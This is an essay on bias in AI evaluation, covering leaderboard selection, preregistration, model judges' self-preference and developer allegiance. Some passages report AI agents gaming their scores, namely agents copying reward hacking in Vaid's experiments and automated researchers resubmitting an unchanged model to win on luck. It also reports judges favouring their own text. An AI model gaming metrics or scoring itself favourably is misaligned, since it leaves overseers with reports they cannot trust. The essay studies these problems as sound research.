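| 2 | 52.0% | 50.9% |
| 5 | 54.1% | 51.8% |
| 10 | 55.4% | 52.4% |
| 20 | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| 100 | 58.9% | 54.0% |

A significance test gives little protection if a researcher tries ten variants and tests the best one as if it were the only one. A win rate of 57.5% on 200 comparisons would normally count as statistically significant. A single variant with no real advantage reaches that rate about 2% of the time, but the best of ten such variants reaches it about 18% of the time.

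The table assumes that the variants' errors are independent. Two checkpoints from the same run, judged on the same prompts, tend to have errors in the same direction, so choosing the higher-scoring one raises the score less. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best of ten averages 53.8% instead of 55.4%.

Choosing the best variant does no harm if the team then reports that variant's win rate on new prompts, where the expected rate is again 50%.

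Repeated checking has a similar effect. If a team tests for a difference after every 40 comparisons and stops as soon as it finds a significant one, five checks raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%.

Companies have used this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of unnamed answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, a lead that corresponds to a 64% win rate. In a test on the real leaderboard, submitting several versions helped even when they were identical or nearly identical.

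Before launching Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private versions on Arena. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) resampled 4,676 Arena matches and estimated that picking the best of 27 versions could add 32 to 56 points to a model's rating, depending on the evaluation setup. That would raise a 50% win rate to between 55% and 58%. Arena's voters are outsiders who don't know whose answers they are reading, but neither safeguard stops a company from choosing among its own results.

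### What happened when other fields registered their plans

Preregistration means publicly recording hypotheses, outcome measures and the planned analysis before seeing the data. Medicine was the first field to require it on a large scale. A 1997 US law led to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry that opened in 2000, where researchers name a trial's main outcome in advance.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

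Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on another heart-related outcome. If their researchers had been able to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, about half of the trials might have reported success, close to the earlier 57%. This is better evidence than the drop, because it shows how much choice was available within the same trials.

Even so, Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the drop. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to improve on it, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. The share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed, so tougher comparison treatments don't explain the result.

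The kinds of outcome also changed. In the paper's list of trials, ten of the 17 early successes concerned measures such as blood pressure, weight or the condition of an artery, while most later trials counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events. This change can't fully explain the drop in successes, because even among trials that counted such events, successes fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

Psychology has a stricter form of preregistration called the registered report. A journal reviews the plan before the study begins and promises to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

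This comparison doesn't prove causation either. Researchers who know that a journal will publish their paper may test riskier ideas, and unusually careful researchers may be more likely to choose the format. The promise of publication also leads researchers to report failures that would otherwise go unpublished, which is a separate benefit from stopping them from changing their analysis.

Another comparison, which excluded registered reports, matched 193 psychology studies with ordinary preregistrations to 193 similar studies without preregistration. Positive results were about equally common in the two groups, at 68% and 69%, although the preregistered studies had larger samples. The gap that Scheel and colleagues found may therefore be due more to early review and guaranteed publication than to the registered plan. An AI team may not change its behaviour much if it posts a plan that nobody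 compares with the finished paper.

### Preregistration in AI research

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that AI research now needs preregistration more than psychology did. The paper concerns experiments in which language models take the place of human subjects, for example by playing economic games. These experiments are cheap to rerun and leave almost every choice to the researcher. Experiments on people also involve many choices, but recruiting subjects is slow and expensive, so nobody can try hundreds of versions. Ordinary machine learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their questions and scoring are fixed.

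A preference-learning study with a model judge is in much the same position once training is over, since trying a new judge prompt costs very little. Human raters cost more, which somewhat limits how many alternatives researchers can try.

To show how much the choices can matter, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6 on the scale used. The models' scores ranged from below zero, meaning the anchor pushed estimates away, to above 1. A researcher could have reported either a consistent human-like bias or none, depending on which models they picked.

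Some of that spread is probably real, because models may well differ in how they respond to different questions. Vaccaro presents the test as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether models anchor. The test does show that a result that holds "across three models" is weak evidence if the researcher chose those models after seeing the results.

The paper's taxonomy of choices covers the whole course of an experiment:

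| Stage | Examples of choices |
|---|---|
| Selecting the agent | Model, version, temperature, limit on computation |
| Setting up its environment | Memory, tools, number of agents |
| Writing prompts | Wording, worked examples, order of instructions |
| Designing the experiment | Tasks, test items, number of samples |
| Processing responses | Retries, refusals, rules for reading an answer |
| Analysing | Outcome measure, statistical test, exclusions |
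| Reporting | Which models and conditions to show, whether to mention pilot studies |

Vaccaro also proposes a template for preregistration. In it, researchers give the exact model version and settings and the full text of every prompt, because small changes in wording can alter the results. They name the main outcome and the statistical test, and say how they will handle refusals. If a language model will score the answers, they fix its version and prompt too. They list every model and prompt they intend to try, and commit to reporting all of them. They say whether they will share the raw outputs, and confirm that data collection hasn't started.

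The template's most useful requirement for AI research may be that researchers report their pilot tests, including how many prompts and models they tried and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. Without this requirement, a researcher could try fifteen prompts, find one that works and preregister only that one, and the registered study would look like a clean test. A researcher could still lie about the pilot tests, but would have to do so in a dated public document.

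Some economists see no point in preregistering an experiment that takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar, since anyone can rerun it. Vaccaro replies that the low cost also makes it easy to try many versions without reporting them. Publishing the code helps others reproduce the final experiment but doesn't reveal the abandoned versions. This argument is persuasive, but the evidence that preregistration reduces the problem is weaker than Vaccaro's paper suggests. The paper cites a comparison of 193 pairs of psychology studies as a sign that the reforms are working, but that comparison found no significant difference between preregistered and non-preregistered studies in positive results or effect sizes.

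Research on misaligned AI behaviour has similar problems. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored existing model answers with different judge settings. The share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the threshold counted. A team could therefore report that its training method had cut misalignment by two-thirds, without changing the model, by using one judge before training and another afterwards. Few researchers would do anything so crude, but they might adjust a judge that seems too harsh on their new model and stop adjusting once the numbers look right.

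Gupta and colleagues ask researchers to say whether each result supports a claim that a model behaves in some way, that the behaviour has consequences, or that a particular cause explains it. Their checklist also includes the judge's version, prompt, settings and decision rule, and a check against human labels. They accept that early exploratory work needn't meet the standards of a final test, as long as researchers don't present it as one. Preregistration would make that distinction easier to check, because a dated plan shows which claims came before the results.

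*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on whether AI agents copy one another's cheating at programming tasks. Before each experiment, a written protocol fixed the sample size, main outcome, comparisons and analysis code, and gave a range for the expected result. Any later amendment includes its date and the reason for it. Language models confirmed each suspected case of cheating without knowing which condition the agent had been in.

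Registration fixed the plan for each experiment, but Vaid could still use surprising results from one to design the next. In one experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In the next, 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they could have seen a teammate do it. A third experiment showed that much of the difference came from a sentence telling team members that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests.

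The paper also separates the planned tests from a pooled analysis that Vaid designed after the experiments. However, the protocols are in the project's own repository, which will become public when the paper does. Until then, readers can't verify the protocols' dates, which they could have done with a public registry.

### A plan for a preference-learning study

Vaccaro's taxonomy deals with models that are already trained, so it has no entry for labelers or for when to stop labeling. A preference-learning study needs entries for both. Suppose a team wants to claim that its new kind of reward model makes a chatbot more helpful to users than a standard reward model does. The numbers below are examples, and the team should set its own before the test begins.

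| Item | What the plan could say |
|---|---|
| Primary outcome | The new system's win rate against the baseline on 1,000 unused prompts, with ties counting as half a win |
| Labelers and raters | 20 contractors label and 20 others judge; none are authors or colleagues; the full instructions are attached |
| Stopping rule | Labeling ends at 10,000 labels and judging at 1,000 comparisons, whatever the results |
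| Exclusions | "Can't tell" counts as a tie and an empty answer as a loss; raters who fail a set number of check questions drop out; nobody relabels a pair |
| Seeds and checkpoints | Five training runs per method, using the last checkpoint of each; the paper reports all five |
| Baseline tuning | Each method gets 20 tuning runs on the same development prompts |
| Judge prompt | The model judge's version, settings and full prompt; its verdict can't replace the human one |
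| Analysis | The team claims an improvement only if the whole 95% confidence interval is above 50%; the code is attached |
| Exploratory | Results by topic or answer length, the authors' own impressions, and anything that they notice later |

The number of comparisons should depend on the smallest improvement that would matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%, a team needs about 200 comparisons. It needs about 780 for 55% and about 4,900 for 52%. It helps to work this out before training, because a team may find that it can't collect enough comparisons to test the claim it hoped to make.

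Those figures treat every comparison as independent, but comparisons of the same trained model aren't. A thousand of them measure that model well but may measure the method poorly, because another training run could turn out better or worse. If the true win rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, a result from one run has a standard error of about 3.4 points, more than twice the 1.6 calculated from the comparisons alone. Spreading the same 1,000 comparisons over five runs reduces the standard error to about 2.1 points.

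A preregistration needs to cover baseline tuning separately, because a fresh test can't correct for unequal tuning. If the team tries 20 settings for its own method and one for the baseline, its system may perform better even on new prompts, but the improvement may come from the extra tuning rather than the new reward model. The team doesn't have to know the best settings in advance to preregister a fair comparison. As *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests, it can register the procedure for choosing them.

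The ban on relabeling may seem harsh, since some labels will be wrong. A team could instead have a second contractor check a random tenth of them. This is acceptable because the rule for choosing which labels to check doesn't depend on how the new system is doing.

Preregistration can't remove a judge's bias. If the team names two of its authors as raters, preregistering that choice only makes their bias known in advance. Hiding the systems' names until the analysis is finished adds further protection, because the analyst then can't tell which decisions favour the new system.

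If a contractor quits or a bug spoils one of the five runs, the team can depart from the plan, as long as it reports in the paper what changed, when, and whether anyone had already seen the results. The team can also write responses to foreseeable problems into the plan, such as repeating a crashed run with the next seed on a list.

### Developing a method and testing it

Many AI researchers would object that nobody can plan the invention of a method. Christiano and colleagues, for example, had to try the alternative before they learned that labeling must continue during training. Sticking to a plan written on the first day would have been a mistake.

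*Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) proposes that researchers first explore freely, use what they find to form a hypothesis, and then preregister the study that tests it. In preference learning, a team can change the labels, reward model and judge prompt as often as it likes during development, and it can look at every result. For a single final test, it then fixes the method, registers the plan, trains the final systems and has raters judge them on prompts it has never used.

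The team can run the locked test only once, and it reports the result even if the new method loses. The team can then develop the method further and try again, but it needs new prompts for the next test and has to report the earlier failure. Otherwise, it could run ten locked tests and report only the best result, which would be no better than trying ten variants and reporting the best one. Having someone outside the team keep the prompts would make it harder for the team to run the test secretly beforehand.

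There is some evidence that preregistration suits machine learning. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) reports on practising researchers who used its template for a prediction exercise. Several might have reported biased estimates of their models' accuracy if they hadn't kept to the protocol. This was a small qualitative interview study, so it can't show how often this would happen elsewhere.

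*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) raises the concern that if preregistered papers look more trustworthy and get accepted more easily, supervisors may steer students towards safe tests and away from exploration. Conferences could reduce that risk by asking for a locked test only when a paper claims that one method beats another. A paper that introduces an idea and shows what it can do would not need one, but would have to make a more modest claim.

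Christiano and colleagues could have used both phases for their backflip experiment. They could have experimented until Hopper flipped, then fixed the settings and trained ten new robots, each on 900 labels from a contractor. They could then have reported how many learned to flip.

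## Language models as judges

Researchers concerned about their own bias can use a language model as the judge. The model does not stand to gain from a publishable result, and it can score thousands of answers cheaply. The researchers' hopes then no longer affect individual verdicts, but they can still affect which model the researchers choose and how they word its instructions. Using a model also adds a new bias, because the judge may favour its own text or text from a system trained on its output.

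### Setting up a model judge

A model judge receives a prompt with a question, one or more answers and usually a rubric listing the qualities to reward. It then scores the answers or chooses between them. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, using a rubric that included correctness and clarity.

Each model scored every answer three times. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97% of the answers, but its scores correlated at only 0.28 with the average of nine human raters and were 23 points too high on average. A judge that makes the same mistake every time will look reliable in a repeat test. The answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, and stronger judges can agree with people much more closely.

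The order of the answers also affects which one a model chooses. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked models to choose between two summaries, then swapped the order and asked again. GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%, so Llama 2 was mostly choosing by position. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average the results. In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) told models that the order and labels were random, but the bias remained.

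The researcher still writes the judge's prompt. Tiwari's was called "Judge Prompt v2", so there was at least one earlier version, as there probably is for most judge prompts. Revising a prompt to make the judge agree better with human raters is sensible, but revising it because the new system scored badly lets the researcher's hopes bias the result again.

The rubric can decide the result when candidates are close. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models rank medical answers with and without a five-part rubric. The two sets of rankings differed on which answer was better in 8.5% of pairs, mostly where the answers were close in quality. Differences of this size might reverse a lead of a few points but would not change a clear win. In the same study, the choice of judge mattered far more than the rubric.

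### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own text. Panickssery and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 for it using news summaries. Each model compared its own summaries with ones by the other models and by people, without being told who wrote which.

The researchers had no human ratings of which summaries were better, but they could still detect a bias. GPT-4 may be right to prefer its own summaries to GPT-3.5's, but if GPT-3.5 also prefers its own to GPT-4's, at least one of them must be wrong. For each pair of models, the rates at which the two preferred their own text added up to more than 100%, which couldn't happen if both were judging by the same standard.

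Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favoured their own text because they recognised it. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. The team then trained versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and the versions that did this better also preferred their own summaries more strongly. They treated this as evidence for a causal link, but not as proof.

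Ansari and colleagues made the most recent measurement, using much stronger models. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the answers unnamed and in random order. The team compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places.

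When eight answers are ranked, moving up one place means beating one more of the other seven, which raises an answer's win rate by about 14 percentage points. The average bias of 1.22 places is therefore about 17 points. The last column below converts the paper's figures in this way.

| Model | Win rate of its answers, judged by itself | Win rate, judged by the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 48% |
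| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99% | 86% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 19% | 14% |

A researcher who used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge its own answers would report an overwhelming success for a model that the other judges rated as average. Scores alone can hide this bias. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers above 94% of competing answers, even though it scored its own 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did. It must have marked the competing answers down even further.

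Self-preference was weaker in a second test, where the models ranked simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient. The average in that test was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judge saw.

A panel of judges reduces the effect of a model's bias towards itself. If all eight models judge and their verdicts count equally, the effect falls to an eighth, from 17 points of win rate to about 2. But a panel, like a group of co-authors, can't cancel a preference that all its members share. The models may share a preference for longer answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places, although longer medical answers may really be more complete.

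### Favouring one's own text or recognising better text

A model can give its own answers a high win rate without being biased. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model far better than its rival may be right to prefer its own answer every time. Claude Opus 5 had the highest win rate in the first column of the table, but most of it was deserved, since the other judges also preferred its answers by a wide margin.

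Questions with checkable answers can help separate a judge's bias towards its own answers from a justified preference for better ones. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used such questions and found that stronger models favoured their own answers more, but that much of this was because those answers were better. Judges also make mistakes on hard questions regardless of who wrote the answers, and some of those mistakes happen to favour the judge's own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* attributes almost 90% of the self-preference in earlier measurements to this kind of uncertainty.

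Preference learning is mostly used for tasks without checkable answers, so Ansari and colleagues' method of holding the answer fixed and changing the judge is more useful there. It controls for some models writing better answers, but it treats the other judges' opinion as the standard. GPT-5.6 Sol might conceivably be the best judge of medicine in the group, and the other seven might be wrong. But the eight models can't all be right to rank themselves higher than their rivals do. A review by doctors could show which judges were right in each case, but it was incomplete when the paper appeared.

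In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the models' own wording from the material being judged. They gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence story elements and had each pick 20 for a story. The models then rated one another's selections without knowing which model had made them. A simple program could still identify the source of a selection about half the time, against 10% by chance.

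Seven of the ten models rated their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge rated Kimi's selections highly too. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the team found an average self-preference of only 0.003 points.

That figure leaves out two judges that gave almost every selection the same scores. With them included, it was 0.18 points and statistically significant, so the estimate is worryingly sensitive to the exclusion. The team also ran an analysis that kept all ten judges and let the bias differ between them, and found no significant self-preference on average.

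Ansari and colleagues found a clear bias in written answers, while Chae and colleagues found little or none in tasks that gave the judge no writing to recognise or prefer. The tasks and models differ too much for a strict comparison, but style is a likely explanation. A model's habits shape what it writes and what it rewards, so hiding which model wrote an answer would not remove the bias.

### Judges related to the training data

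Many teams train a new model (the student) on text from a stronger one, then use the stronger one as the judge. The judge may favour the student's text because it resembles the judge's own. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps the student.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained copies of a smaller model, each on one set of answers, and compared the copies in pairs on two standard sets of questions. If a student's win rate is *a* with its own teacher as judge and *b* with the rival's teacher as judge, its leakage score is

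$$\frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

The team averaged this over the two students in a pair. With Mistral 7B as the student model, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. That corresponds to each teacher giving its own student a win rate of about 62%, if the two students are equally good and both teachers are equally biased. The score for Llama and Gemini was 16.4%, but for GPT-4o and Llama it was almost zero, so a shared history doesn't always produce a bias.

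The team then varied the relationship for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair. The last column converts each score into the win rate a judge would give its related student if the two students were equally good.

| Relationship between judge and student | Leakage score | Win rate for an equal student |
|---|---|---|
| Student trained on the judge's answers | 23.6% | 62% |
| Student trained on answers from a model that had learned from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% | 60% to 61% |
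| Student trained on answers from a close relative of the judge | 8.9% | 54% |
| Student trained on answers from a more distant relative | 2.8% | 51% |
| Student trained on the judge's preferences | 5.2% | 53% |

The last row is the closest match to a researcher who both labels and judges. The judge first chose one answer from each pair, the student learned from those choices, and the same judge then scored the student. The small bias is encouraging. A student probably picks up less of a judge's style from choices between two answers than from full answers to copy. But this is one experiment with one pair of judges, and longer training on preferences might pass on more of the judge's style.

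The judges favoured their own students' text without being able to recognise it. When Li and colleagues asked them to pick it out, they did about as well as guessing, or worse. The text did contain identifying traces, since a small program trained to tell the three students apart was right 82% of the time. In a later run, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the GPT-4o and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it almost as much. Recognition may still drive a model's preference for its own text, as Panickssery and colleagues proposed, but a judge can evidently be biased towards its students' text without recognising it.

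### Telling a judge who wrote the text

Labels can shift a model's verdict, as they can a human reader's. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues described some selections of story elements to the judges as "your own selection" and others as the work of "another language model". The same selection scored 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale when it was labeled as the judge's own, whether or not the label was true, and the difference was in the same direction for all ten judges. For research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points out of 10 and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

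In Ansari and colleagues' study, showing judges the real model names reduced self-preference by only 0.09 places, about 8% of the total. Panickssery and colleagues had found that on one set of news articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to whichever summary carried their own name, but on the other set the labels made no clear difference.

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) found that labelling a text as the judge's own can also lower its rating. Four models wrote 4,800 statements on contested subjects such as lockdowns and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, one without a source and nine with labels such as "a person from France" or the name of a model, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

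When no source was given, the models agreed with one another's statements more than 90% of the time on average. Three of the four agreed less when told that they had written the statement themselves. Attributing a statement to a person from China lowered agreement in all four, most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. In one case, its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0%, on the grounds that a Chinese person would be expected to hold the opposite view.

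These ratings measure agreement with an opinion rather than the quality of a text, which may be why the "own" label had a different effect than it did for Chae and colleagues. Since even the direction of the effect varies, a team can't safely correct for it afterwards, and it is simpler to leave the label out.

Training may make a judge less sensitive to reputation. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a system that reads descriptions of two research ideas and predicts which will do better on a set of benchmarks. It was right 77% of the time. They then added the names of famous laboratories, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to the descriptions of the losing ideas. The system's accuracy barely changed, which suggests that it did not favour big names.

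The system was a version of GPT-4.1 that the team had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs with known results. It had therefore learned what predicts success, and a laboratory's name may add little to that. An ordinary model judge hasn't had this training. The test also concerned other people's reputations, so it can't show whether the system would favour an idea labelled as its own.

### AI systems that do research and score it

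*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, which includes graphic design and planning research projects. In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

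Epoch's staff graded the work by hand, so the strong models weren't just rightly preferring stronger work. They may have favoured their own output, or they may have missed its flaws. Either would be a problem for an AI system that runs its own experiments and judges which ones succeeded.

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers don't score their own work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes teams of five agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, that tried to reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy in small open models. An agent proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and submitted it to a separate program, which scored it on three to five benchmarks and returned only the totals.

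Before each training run, the agent wrote a short paper on the method, and the system froze the paper so that the agent couldn't change the reasoning in it to fit the result. This works like a small preregistration, although the agents could use each result to design the next method.

The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, with the lowest figure for sycophancy and the highest for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a goal is measured). But each was the best of 44 to 221 attempts, so some of the apparent gain was probably luck. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope that luck would raise its score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

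A held-out benchmark guards against this. For each problem, the team kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, under a separate user account that they had no permission to read. The method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten problems. Neither luck on the visible benchmarks nor tricks that fit only those benchmarks would carry over to the hidden one, so at least part of each improvement was real.

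The protection weakens once the hidden scores influence a choice. Chen and colleagues took the leading methods and ran further tests on whichever scored highest on the held-out benchmark. They acknowledge that the benchmark could no longer serve as the final test of those methods, so they used an automated audit called Petri instead. In Petri, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented new scenarios, talked to the trained model and judged its behaviour.

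The judge therefore came from the same model family as the researcher. The usual cause of self-preference was mostly absent, because the rules banned training on text from Claude or any larger model, and about three-quarters of the methods used the small model's own output. But if Claude models share a mistaken idea of what counts as sycophancy, the agents might train for it and the judge might reward it. Human ratings of a sample of the conversations would help reveal this.

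A hidden benchmark also can't correct a poor definition of the problem. The held-out test for power seeking used other games from the same benchmark that the agents were already optimising, so any flaw in how that benchmark defines power seeking would also affect the held-out test. Hidden benchmarks don't detect side effects either, so the team checked for those separately, but its test of instruction following could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods passed that test even though their scores fell, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

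In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and directly optimised the model's score on the Petri audit. After more than 50 attempts, its best version scored 65%, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. Because Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, the 65% is closer to a training score than to an independent test result.

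## Outside raters and independent evaluators

People outside a research team are less likely to share its taste or to care which system wins. Researchers in psychotherapy and education have long compared the findings of a method's developers with those of other people. In both fields the developers report larger benefits, but the reasons have been hard to establish.

### Therapists who test their own therapy

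Psychotherapy researchers use the term "researcher allegiance" for a researcher's belief that one therapy is better than others. They usually infer this belief from a trial's published report, for instance when one of its authors invented the therapy.

*Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) combined 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.26 between researchers' allegiance to a therapy and trial results. Trials tended to favour the therapy their researchers believed in, but allegiance accounted for only about 7% of the variation in results (0.26 squared). The correlation also varied with the reviewers' own belief in allegiance bias, so reviewers who measure this bias may be biased themselves.

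*A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) compared trials with and without an allegiant author, using 240 trials from 30 meta-analyses. The ratio of odds ratios was 0.76 (interval 0.60 to 0.97), inverted here to match the medical reviews, so a figure below 1 means larger benefits in the allegiant trials. The ratio was 0.42 where an author had developed the therapy and also trained or supervised the therapists, though that figure comes from only six meta-analyses. Those authors were in much the same position as a researcher who designs a preference-learning method and labels its training data.

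Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012), in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, found that researchers' allegiance explained 12% of the variation in results across 29 comparisons between treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder that work about equally well. If researchers favored therapies only because they worked better, allegiance should have had no connection with these results.

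It is still possible that believers deliver their therapy better. Dragioti and colleagues found an allegiance effect only in trials where nobody had checked whether therapists delivered the treatment as intended (a ratio of 0.65, against 1.01 where somebody had). They took this as a sign of bias, but better delivery would produce the same pattern, because checking delivery brings everyone closer to the developers' standard and so removes their advantage. *Investigator allegiance and the evaluation of psychotherapy outcome research* warns against treating allegiance as a proven cause when it may only accompany one, and these trials don't show which it is.

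A preference-learning method could also work better when its developers use it. That advantage would be real, but other people who adopt the method wouldn't get it. The gap between developers' and outsiders' results therefore matters to anyone deciding whether to use the method, even if bias doesn't contribute to it.

### Developers who test their own school programmes

In education, the developer of a reading or maths programme often runs or pays for the studies of it. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, compared such studies with independent ones in a US government database. When both kinds of study tested the same programme, the developers' studies found effects 1.7 times as large on average, so better programmes alone can't explain the difference.

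The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research* describes an earlier draft that covered 96 independent studies and 73 developer studies. Only 18 programmes had both kinds, and for those the gains were about 80% higher in the developer studies. The factor of 1.7 therefore depends on fairly few programmes.

Most of these studies measured test scores, which leave little room for biased grading, so something else probably explains the developers' advantage. Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers leave disappointing studies unpublished. A company can choose not to report a failed trial, whereas a government or foundation that funds an independent study expects a report whatever the result.

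Withholding weak results could by itself produce a gap of about this size. Suppose a programme has a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and study results vary around that with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the developer withholds every study that finds an effect below 0.15, about 40% of studies go unpublished. The rest average 0.33, or 1.6 times the true effect, even though each one reports its own data accurately.

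Developers can also choose a favourable test. Cheung and Slavin reviewed 645 education studies and found effects roughly twice as large on tests the experimenters had made as on independent ones, according to Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *RESEARCH Methods / Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021). In a later study, Wolf found that neither better delivery nor study quality explained this kind of difference. The two kinds of test seemed to measure largely different skills. A team that writes its own test prompts for a chatbot can also choose ones that favour its work, even if it only means to test what it was trying to improve.

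Outside raters can remove the authors' influence on individual verdicts, but they would not correct either problem. That would also require someone other than the authors to choose the test and have the right to publish the result.

### The case of Alpaca

Its own authors, hired workers and model judges have all evaluated Alpaca, a chatbot from Stanford University. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues announced it in *Alpaca* in March 2023, having instruction-tuned a small open model, LLaMA 7B, on 52,000 example answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. In blind pairwise comparisons, the five student authors preferred Alpaca 90 times and text-davinci-003 89 times. The result surprised them, but they called the evaluation preliminary and acknowledged that it might be limited in scale and diversity.

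Two later projects tested Alpaca against the same baseline. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) recruited judges from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. *AlpacaEval* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used language models as judges.

| | *Alpaca* | *AlpacaFarm* | *AlpacaEval* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Five student authors, blind | Crowd workers | GPT-4 |
| Prompts | Self-Instruct test | 805 from five sources | The same 805, slightly edited |
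| Limit on answer length | Not reported | 300 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
| Alpaca's win rate | 50.3% | 40.7% | 26.5% |

The top and bottom rows differ in almost every respect, so comparing them doesn't show that the authors inflated their result.

The model itself is probably the same or nearly the same. Dubois and colleagues describe Alpaca 7B as LLaMA 7B trained on all 52,000 examples and list it as "SFT 52k". They don't say whether they used the original weights or retrained the model with the same recipe.

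Chance could explain part of the gap between the authors and the workers. The authors' 179 verdicts have a margin of error of about 7 points, and the 9.6-point difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 18 points. The announcement doesn't explain why a test with 252 tasks produced only 179 verdicts.

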